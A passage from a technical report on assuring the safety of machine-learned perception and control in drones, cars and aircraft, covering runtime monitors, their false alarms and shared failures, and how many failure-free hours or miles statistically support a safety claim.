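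The mathematical proof covers only the original ellipsoid, and only for the linear model. For the enlarged region, Curcio and colleagues claim with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs break a limit or miss the promised performance. Supporting that claim takes at least 459 runs, even if none fail. The runs start at points spread evenly across the region, and in 12 dimensions about 72% of an ellipsoid's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius. The 1% bound therefore applies mostly to starts near the edge and does not estimate the failure rate in normal flight.

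The method still finds problems that ordinary training does not reveal. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning broke the drone's limits on 5% to 48% of runs from the original region, even though their training scores had levelled off. Training on 1,000 processor cores took about 2 hours for the cart, 14 for the drone, and 32 for a version of the drone controller trained with added noise.

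### Wider margins for unfamiliar inputs

A fixed error bound fails when the camera meets something unlike the calibration data. Yun and Azizan therefore let the bound grow with the network's uncertainty. They begin with a barrier condition that Sarah Dean and colleagues adapted to imperfect perception in 2021:

(estimated dh/dt) − ε(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h)

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state and u is the control action. The constants a and b reflect how quickly the other terms change with the state. A larger ε makes the condition stricter, so the filter steers away from an obstacle earlier.

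In the new version, ε equals φ times an uncertainty score. One way to get the score is to train several copies of the network and measure how much their answers differ. φ is the largest ratio of actual error to score on familiar data, excluding inputs with unusual scores. If φ is 2 metres per unit, a score of 0.5 gives a margin of 1 metre, and a score of 2 in fog gives 4 metres.

They tried the filter on a simulated racing car whose network had learned to locate small round obstacles. When the car faced large squares, triangles and stars, an ordinary barrier filter allowed collisions in 18% of 1,000 runs, and the adaptive filter allowed none. In a second simulation, a four-legged robot trained on a sphere in clear light had to avoid a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. Collisions fell from 97 in 100 runs to none.

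These results are encouraging but do not prove safety. Dean's guarantee holds only if ε is at least as large as the true error. With the uncertainty score that let the car reach its goal most often, the margin covered the error in distance in about 21% of cases. The theorem does not explain why the car was safe in the other cases. The filter can also relax its condition, at a penalty, when no action satisfies it. No collisions in 100 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

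The score that gave better coverage produced margins so wide that the car stopped short of its goal in 66% of runs. A small robot can stand still when uncertainty is high, but an aircraft on approach would have to go around, and no airline would accept that on two-thirds of approaches.

### Checking what the proof assumes

The landing proof assumes the equation of motion, the 1-metre error bound and the 0.3-metre gust limit, and algebra cannot confirm any of them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) separates two requirements, correctness and conformance, in what it calls a perception contract. Correctness means that the vehicle stays in its invariant set if errors stay within the stated bound. Conformance means that the real network's errors do stay within that bound throughout the stated conditions. The inequality V + 5W ≤ 5 establishes correctness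 for every case at once, but only data can support conformance.

An experiment by Miao and colleagues shows what happens when conformance is incomplete. They simulated a car that uses a camera to follow its lane and the vehicle ahead in several kinds of weather, and collected 45 scenarios in which perception errors led to a safety violation. They used a second network to estimate which true states could have produced each reading, and made the controller act on the riskiest of them. This prevented the violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the learned set of possible states did not contain the true one.

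For the landing example, a developer would check the error bound by flying approaches with an accurate independent position reference and comparing it with the detector's output. The reference also tests the equation and the gust limit. From each second of recorded flight, the developer calculates

r = e(next) − 0.8e + 0.2v

If the equation and the gust limit are right, r never exceeds 0.3 metres in either direction. A larger value means that at least one of them is wrong, so the proof fails. The flights have to include the haze and wind that the safety region is supposed to cover.

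If the error bound and the limit on r both held throughout 299 randomly chosen approaches, the developer can say with 95% confidence that they hold on at least 99% of approaches of that kind. The proof then lets the developer say, with the same confidence, that the aircraft stays within 5 metres on at least 99% of such approaches. It does not increase the confidence, but it extends checks on single seconds of flight to every order in which errors and gusts could occur.

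The drone experiments of Curcio and colleagues show how much a safety calculation depends on its model. The linear controller had a mathematical certificate, and in a detailed simulator it flew about as well as the two neural controllers, which had only statistical evidence. On the real drone it was slower, and it failed when a powerful fan blew across the course, while the neural controllers completed the course. Curcio and colleagues attribute the linear controller's poor performance mainly to the mismatch between its model and the real drone. Their controllers from the first stage of training had a similar problem. They had passed their statistical check in one simulator but could not complete the course in a more detailed one.

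Some assumptions can only be checked while the system is operating. GUARDIAN's guarantee requires the range of possible positions to stay small near the edge of the safe set. Rober and colleagues say that the vehicle must test this at every step, because no one can predict how strongly an attack will affect a particular image. When such a check fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and the vehicle needs a fallback that does not depend on the guarantee.

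## Detecting when the component leaves its safe region

A safe region protects people only while the vehicle stays inside it, and a network's output usually looks the same inside and outside it. For example, a runway detector still draws boxes in fog. A vehicle can leave the region despite careful planning, because weather and traffic change during a trip. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which sets out a safety case for automated vehicles, treats exits from the operational design domain (ODD) as inevitable. It therefore argues separately that the vehicle measures each ODD parameter correctly, that it recognises an exit from those measurements, and that it then responds safely.

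### What a monitor can check

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits. For the runway detector, it could check the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone. Engineers can verify such simple rules by ordinary methods, but the rules cover only listed conditions that a sensor can measure.

An input monitor detects images unlike the training data, without needing a list of hazards. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The component can still be wrong on images similar to the training data, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that developers should judge monitors by how well they discard the component's wrong predictions.

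An output monitor checks the component's answers or the internal values behind them. If the runway's reported position jumps 200 metres sideways between two frames, at least one of the answers is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a detected object's position or size is missing from a stored dictionary. Such a check can miss an error that is plausible and stays the same from frame to frame.

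Developers can also train a second model to recognise when changes in the operating environment make a component's performance unsafe. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*.

### Learned monitors that look ahead

Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, train a monitor to predict from recent observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. They define the ODD as the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system, which is closer to this report's safety region. A sequence of observations is inside the ODD if every possible continuation over the next d steps (the prediction horizon) still meets the safety requirement.

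The method treats the trained system as a black box:

1. Simulate many runs and record whether the system breaks the requirement within the horizon.
2. Train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict this from the observations.
3. Run more simulations to find cases that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Add those cases to the training data and repeat.

Cluitmans's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, applied a variant to a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one and braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, collisions were very rare and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex ones, the trees overfitted and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. The thesis also counts late alarms, which correctly predict a collision but leave too little time for braking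 to prevent it.

A longer prediction horizon gives more time to react but makes prediction harder. In the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), predicting only one or two steps ahead led to reactions that came too late. The false rejection rate on normal runs rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, but was only 2% at eight.

### A comparison on runway detection

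Dario and colleagues put an ODD monitor, an input monitor and an output monitor around the same runway detector. The ODD monitor checked position and attitude against an approach cone. The input monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy (the variety of grey levels) and the number of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. The output monitor stored the ranges of values that the network's last layer had produced for correct detections, and rejected anything outside them.

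Each monitor received three scores, each a share of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted its answer. Availability cost is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected its answer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

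| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and output | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about two-fifths of the errors. Answers that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time. The output monitor did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting the same number at random.

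The loss of availability is a partly misleading measure of the ODD monitor, because the monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the cone even when the detector gets them right. Even so, Dario and colleagues say availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

On artificially degraded images, the input monitor rejected nearly every image with random grain, even at the lowest severity, where the detector was still right on 68% of these images. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the detector's errors.

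### A flight test over mannequins

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DLR's monitor on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network was used to detect people on the landing site, represented by mannequins, through a downward-facing camera. The network's operational design domain (ODD) covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a geofence, a virtual border around the permitted area.

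Each condition had its own sub-monitor. The software calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite-navigation altitude. The geofence monitor tracked whether the aircraft was inside the boundary, close to crossing it or already across it. Other checks measured the same four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used. A software switch marked the detections as trustworthy only if every check passed.

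The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and deliberately broke at least one ODD limit in six of them, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images. On the labelled images, precision (the share of reported people who were actually present) was 0.74 and recall was 0.51. When they kept only the images inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

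This is good evidence that the chosen limits matter, but the size of the improvement depends on how many images the team took outside them. The ODD monitor also does not help with the 13% of mannequins that the network missed inside the limits.

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure, however, stayed at or below 0.01, compared with a minimum of 0.1 on the other flights. A monitor without that measure would probably have missed the blur.

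DLR did not connect the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights did not test a response. In the design, a warning light comes on, a counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot decides whether to abort.

### What to do after an alarm

A car can hand control to a driver, continue with reduced performance, or stop. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires a safe handover and the ability to stop if the driver does not respond. A driverless taxi has no one to hand over to, so it has to slow down or stop. A landing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the pilot must either continue with other guidance or abandon the landing and climb away.

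A system can also depend less on the component by acting more cautiously. Miao and colleagues, for example, made a lane-following car respond to the riskiest of the states consistent with each camera reading. Those states included the true one for 91.2% of held-out test readings, so the method still needs another fallback for the rest.

Every response takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving towards the boundary meanwhile. The alarm therefore has to sound inside the boundary by at least

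margin = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the speed of approach to the boundary, t₁ is the time to detect the problem, t₂ the time to decide and t₃ the time for the action to take effect.

Suppose a gust pushes the aircraft sideways at 2 metres per second, and the monitor takes 1 second to respond, the pilot 2 and the aircraft another 3 to stop the drift. The alarm must then sound 12 metres before the aircraft reaches the edge of the cone. At 6,000 metres from the runway, where the cone extends 314 metres to each side, the alarm can wait until the aircraft is 302 metres off the centreline. At 280 metres from the runway, the cone extends only 15 metres to each side, so the alarm must sound at 3 metres. On a 3-degree descent at 70 metres per second, the aircraft would also lose up to 22 of its remaining 31 metres of height in those 6 seconds. Normal corrections near the runway would often trigger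 an alarm set at 3 metres.

On a motorway, the margin needed for a handover can exceed the distance at which the car can detect the problem. A 2022 amendment to Regulation 157, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Suppose that at that speed the car takes 1 second to detect a problem, gives the driver 10 seconds to respond, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 36 metres during detection, 361 while waiting for the driver, and 163 while braking, a total of 560. If its sensors detect a fog bank 300 metres ahead, it doesn't have time to attempt a handover, but it can stop in about 200 metres if it brakes immediately.

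Monitors that predict collisions give much shorter warnings than this handover needs. *EvoEye* (2026), a driving monitor, detected all 25 safety violations in one set of tests, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds, and 98 of 99 in another, with a median of 2.8 seconds. A simpler rule based on the time left before impact gave 1.1 seconds. If braking starts at once, a car at 50 km/h can stop on dry asphalt, but not on wet, within the 15 metres it would cover in 1.1 seconds. The 39 metres it would cover in 2.8 seconds is enough on either surface. To hand over to a person, the system needs an earlier sign, such as falling visibility or a forecast.

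Designers also have to decide when the component may take over again. Torens and colleagues point out that ASTM F3269, the standard practice they follow, leaves the switching thresholds to the designer. With a single threshold, a vehicle near the edge of the safe region can switch repeatedly between the component and its fallback. A stricter threshold for returning to the component prevents most of this.

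### The failure rate that remains

If a component fails at a rate λ and the monitor and fallback together prevent a share c of those failures from causing harm, the residual rate is

λ(1 − c)

Suppose the component fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 95% of failures in time. The remaining 5% amount to one failure in 20,000 hours.

The 95% has to include every step of the response. If the sensors detect 98% of dangerous conditions, 98% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback works in 99% of those cases, the whole response succeeds in about 95% of dangerous conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking some of these steps in service, for example by measuring the share of snowfall that the vehicle fails to detect and the success rate of its emergency manoeuvres. UN News (2026) reported that new UN rules for automated driving systems also require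 manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously.

Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of failures requires testing it on 59 representative failures without a miss. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take about 59,000 hours of operation. Developers usually have to rely on simulated or deliberately induced failures instead, so they also have to show that these resemble the real ones.

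### When the component and the monitor fail together

The calculation stops being valid if the conditions that cause the component to fail also disable the monitor. Let β be the share of the component's failures that come from such conditions. If the monitor catches none of these and 95% of the others, the residual rate is

λ(β + (1 − β)(1 − c))

| Share of failures that also disable the monitor | Residual failure rate |
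|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 hours |
| 1% | 1 in 16,800 hours |
| 10% | 1 in 6,900 hours |
| 50% | 1 in 1,900 hours |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

A second monitor helps little if it has the same weakness as the first. If a component fails once every 1,000 hours, two independent monitors that each catch 95% of failures would reduce the rate of undetected failures to one in 400,000 hours. If 10% of the component's failures disable both monitors, the rate is about one in 9,800 hours.

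Dario and colleagues' output monitor caught 20% of the detector's errors on the original images, but only 6% on images with heavy random grain. The monitor reads the network's internal values, and the grain distorts those too.

A first step is to separate the monitor's software from the learned component's. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), based on interviews with practitioners, lists as one difficulty keeping the learned component from interfering with the monitor, for example through shared memory. Running the two on separate computers does not help if both use images from the same camera and there is a raindrop on its lens. For a runway detector, an independent check could compare the estimated position with the instrument landing system or satellite navigation. DLR's drone measured height, speed and position without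 the camera, but its image checks used the same camera and computer as the network.

Monitors that use separate sensors can still miss the same condition if the specification omits it. In the take-off example, two independent ODD monitors would both accept the unusually warm air, because the specification did not list temperature. Developers can look for such gaps by measuring, for each kind of condition, the share of component failures that the monitors catch.

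### False alarms

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually delays real ones. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem, minimising the detection delay while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen value.

Suppose an input monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of them, or 360 an hour. If it raises an alarm only after three rejections in a row, and the errors are independent, it raises a false alarm about once in 28 hours. Waiting for the two extra images delays each alarm by 0.2 seconds. If each false rejection instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the monitor raises about 29 false alarms an hour.

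Measured false-trigger rates can be high. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.34 false triggers a minute, or about 20 an hour, for a driving monitor in ordinary city traffic, although the estimate rests on two triggers in under six minutes. On highway recordings outside the monitor's intended domain, the rate was 7.5 a minute.

A monitor that is allowed few false alarms may miss most of the events it is meant to catch. *BATON* (2026) tests models that predict when control will pass between a driver and the automation. At one false alarm per driving hour, none caught more than 28% of the events. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a model tuned to raise a false alarm in about 2% of uneventful time windows predicted 33% of driver takeovers, and only 20% at least a second early. These events are not component failures, but a monitor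 that caught 28% of component failures would reduce uncaught failures from one in 1,000 hours to one in about 1,400.

If a monitor raises one false alarm an hour and the component fails once in 1,000 hours, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. People then tend to respond late or not at all. If a pilot acts on half of the real alarms, the effective catch rate falls from 95% to 47.5%, and about one failure every 1,900 hours goes unhandled.

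Operators may also loosen the monitor or switch it off. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing most of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ground system that warns controllers of low-flying aircraft gave so many nuisance alarms that the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over nearly all of its coverage area.

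An automatic fallback responds to every alarm, and unnecessary responses carry their own risk. If one sudden stop in 10,000 causes a crash, a driverless taxi that stops suddenly for one false alarm an hour will crash about once in 10,000 hours from those stops alone. That is twice the residual rate of one in 20,000 hours that the monitor was supposed to achieve.

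## Calculating what failure-free hours or miles show

Safety regions, proofs and monitors all aim to make harmful failures rare. The most direct check is to put the system into use and count its failures, but a good system has few. If a driverless taxi fleet drives 10 million miles without injuring anyone, its observed injury rate is zero, but its true rate is almost certainly higher. We can calculate how high the true rate could be before this record would be implausible.

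### The rule of three

Suppose that failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate λ per mile. The number of failures in T miles then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λT) (λT)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−λT). To get an upper confidence bound, we look for the rate at which a record with no failures would have only a 5% chance:

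e^(−λT) = 0.05 ⇒ λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 ⇒ λ ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The taxi fleet's bound is 3 injuries per 10 million miles, or 0.3 per million. The earlier figure of 299 tests to show a failure rate below 1% comes from almost the same calculation, since 3 divided by 1% is 300.

The number 3 depends only on the confidence level. It falls to 0.69 for 50% confidence and rises to 4.6 for 99%.

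If the fleet has k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. We solve

Σ e^(−m) mⁱ / i! = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

for m, and the bound is m/T. The last column of the table applies this to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for US drivers in 2013.

| Failures | m | Bound divided by observed rate | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
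|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 964 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.7 | 1,556 million |

One injury in the taxi fleet's last mile would therefore raise the fleet's bound from 0.30 to 0.47 injuries per million miles. The bound gets proportionally closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate, because larger counts vary less relative to their size.

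### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound at or above the true rate. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 1 failure per million miles and it drives 3 million miles. If it has no failures, the bound is just under 1 per million, which is too low. If it has one failure, the bound is 1.58 per million, which is above the true rate, and more failures raise it further. The fleet has a 5% chance of no failures, so the bound is too low in about 1 such trial in 20.

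The probability that this particular fleet's rate is below the bound depends on both the test data and what we believed about the fleet before the test. The rule of three uses no such belief, so its result does not mean that this probability is 95%, though people often read it that way.

The 5% holds only if the tester fixes the distance in advance and counts every failure. A company that restarted its count after each failure would eventually get 3 million failure-free miles from the same fleet, after an average of about 19 million miles.

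### How far cars must drive to match or beat people

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They asked three questions about each of three benchmarks of human driving.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
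|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first distance is the shortest because it assumes no deaths, and only a very safe fleet is likely to have none. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles and have a 9% chance of none. To have an 80% chance of none, a fleet would need a death rate about one-thirteenth of the human rate.

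Estimating a rate takes longer because it needs many failures. A count of x failures typically varies by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

Beating the benchmark requires telling apart two rates that are close together. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet 20% safer about 43. The fleet's count would vary by about 6.6, so the gap of 11 is just large enough for a 95% test if the fleet has its expected 43 deaths. About half the time it would have more and fail the test, even though it is safer. To raise its chance of passing to 80%, it has to drive

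n = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's. The two constants come from the bell curve, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing. The result is 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion.

A weaker claim needs fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock suggest that regulators might accept evidence that the fleet is no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If "slightly" means 10%, a fleet that is truly 20% safer needs about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

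Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. The years they quote assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars would take five months. The distances do not depend on fleet size, but they are optimistic because they treat the human fatality rate as exactly known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

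### One failure in a billion flight hours

For civil transport aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 1,000 years.

The target is still sensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it corresponds to a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has even one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. That implies the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total. If it flew them all without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per 100 million hours, still 30 times the target.

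### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Developers rarely rely on test hours alone, so the 1993 paper also examines what other evidence they could add. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar argument that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Their main example must meet a stricter target, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

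Engineers might instead fix each fault as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. The fixes help less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended such a curve for one small program until it reached their target failure rate. By that curve, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Such curves also assume that fixes work, although a fix can introduce a new fault.

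Redundancy does not remove the need for very long tests, because its benefit depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each answer once a second, and each is wrong once in a million answers. If their errors are independent, two of them are wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If not, two could be wrong together as often as about once in 100 hours. To find out whether the errors are independent, testers would have to observe joint failures about as rare as those the reliability target allows. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would suggest. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing none.

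Failures were not independent where researchers could measure them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, just as a raindrop on a lens can make both a runway detector and its monitor fail.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Their example needs 1.14 million years of testing with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years with one input a day and a test that takes a tenth of a second. Simulation could make testing a runway detector similarly fast, since each flight has only one approach, but it would measure failures only in the simulated world, like the boundary tests described earlier. If a simulator ran an approach in one second, 1,000 processors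 could run 3 billion approaches in about five weeks.

Developers can also cite a record of successful projects. If we start with no opinion about a development method and it succeeds on all of its first n projects, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that if engineers achieved such a low failure rate, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. The argument is about evidence and doesn't imply that such systems are unsafe. Because it rests on arithmetic, it applies to neural networks as well as to conventional software.

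One response is to design the larger system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Aviation's software guidance instead specified good development practice and set no numerical failure rate. Standards still disagree about how useful numerical failure rates are. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also says that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

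### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian inference instead lets an assessor combine the test record with earlier evidence. The assessor expresses uncertainty about the failure rate as a prior, a probability distribution showing how likely they think each rate is before the test.

The simplest case has only two possible death rates. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a new taxi fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers, and sees a 10% chance that it is only as safe as they are. The fleet then drives 69 million miles without a death.

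1. The prior is 90% for the safe rate and 10% for the human rate.
2. The chance of the record is e^(−λT), which is 99% at the safe rate and 47% at the human rate.
3. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.893 and 0.047.
4. Dividing each product by their sum gives 95% and 5%.

These last figures are the posterior, or updated belief. An assessor who accepts the prior can say that the fleet has a 95% probability of being safer than human drivers, a statement that a classical confidence level does not justify.

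Real assessors face a continuous range of possible rates, so they need a probability curve over all of them, and its shape can imply beliefs that nobody holds. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every rate from 0 to 1 death per mile as equally likely. It gives almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but it also implies, before any testing, odds of a million to one against a car that causes less than one death per million miles. The shape of the curve hardly matters when a test produces many failures, but it can strongly affect the answer when a test produces none.

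Littlewood and Strigini assumed one form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. Under that assumption, a system that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of running as long again without failure. To have a 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must already have run a billion hours without failure.

### Assuming only what the assessor can justify

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need for a complete curve. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and a group of researchers including Littlewood and Strigini has developed it since. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to automated cars as follows:

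1. The assessor states an engineering goal ε, a very low failure rate that the developers aimed for, and a confidence θ that the system meets it.
2. The assessor also states a floor, a rate that no vehicle could beat because of hazards such as tyre failures.
3. Many priors satisfy both statements, and the method considers all of them.
4. For a claim that the rate is at most p, it uses the prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence after the test.

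If the record has no failures, that worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal, the rate at which a system that meets the goal is least likely to have a clean record. The remaining probability is just above p, where an unacceptable system is most likely to have a clean record. The example with two rates is this worst case, with ε at a hundredth of the human rate and θ at 90%.

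For 95% confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With the same goal, showing a failure rate as low as the human one takes 69 million miles if θ is 90%, 273 million if it is 50% and 476 million if it is 10%. RAND's 275 million miles are therefore enough for an assessor who is about half sure that the goal has been met, but not for one who is less sure.

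No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal, ε. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably no higher than ε, so it could be exactly ε.

### More miles after a death

The method becomes much more demanding once deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues compare it with other methods on two records, one with 43 deaths and one with a single death. The conservative figures use θ = 90% and a floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative to the uniform prior, gives more weight to low rates.

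| Method | 43 deaths, claim of 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death, claim of 0.412 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's formula | 4.97 billion | 243 million |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The first row is not comparable with the others because it uses RAND's formula, which gives the distance needed to show that a fleet with the claimed rate is better than human drivers. The other rows give the distance needed to show that the fleet's rate is no higher than claimed. The classical calculation comparable with those rows is the one for k failures at the start of this section, which gives the same figures as the uniform prior. The conservative method requires about 12 times as many miles as the uniform prior after 43 deaths and 3.4 times as many after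 one.

With the same 90% prior, one death raises the total distance needed to show that the fleet matches the human rate from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The larger increase comes from a change in the worst-case prior. Before a death, that prior places the 90% probability of meeting the goal at the goal itself. After a death, it places the 90% at the lowest rate the prior allows, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. At that rate, all the driving in the United States would cause one death in more than 300 years. Even a single death is almost incompatible with such a rate, so the posterior confidence falls sharply and the fleet needs far more miles to restore it.

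The floor therefore matters a great deal. If it were one death in 10¹² miles, the 3.88 billion in the table would fall to about 2.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues offer their value as an example and say assessors would estimate the real one from accident statistics.

The worst prior also depends on the claim, so an assessor cannot find it once and reuse it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst case for the chance that a system will get through a stated amount of future use without failure. Suppose the fleet with the 90% prior has driven 690 million miles without a death and will drive as many again. In the worst case, the chance of a death on the second stretch is 9.7%. The worst prior for the claim about the human rate would give only 7.3%. The most troublesome rate for this new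 claim is one death in about 870 million miles, which is low enough to have gone unnoticed so far but high enough to add to the risk on the second stretch.

### How much of the claim comes from the prior

Critics of Bayesian claims object that the confidence often comes mainly from the prior, and the taxi example supports them. The 69 million clean miles alone give a classical confidence of only 53% that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. With a 95% prior, the formula would require no driving.

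Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem at aviation's scale. Suppose a system has run 1,000 hours without failure, and an assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. Littlewood and Strigini give two example priors that lead to this conclusion. Under one, the chance was already about 46% before the test, and under the other it was almost 50%, so the 1,000 hours add little.

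Zhao and colleagues can reply that every Bayesian method needs a prior, and that in theirs the assessor states a few numbers that others can challenge. With the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the assumptions are implicit in the shape of a curve and harder to see. A learned driving system may also have a simpler safety system behind it that developers can verify by ordinary methods, and Zhao and colleagues propose basing the 90% on how often such verification has succeeded for similar systems.

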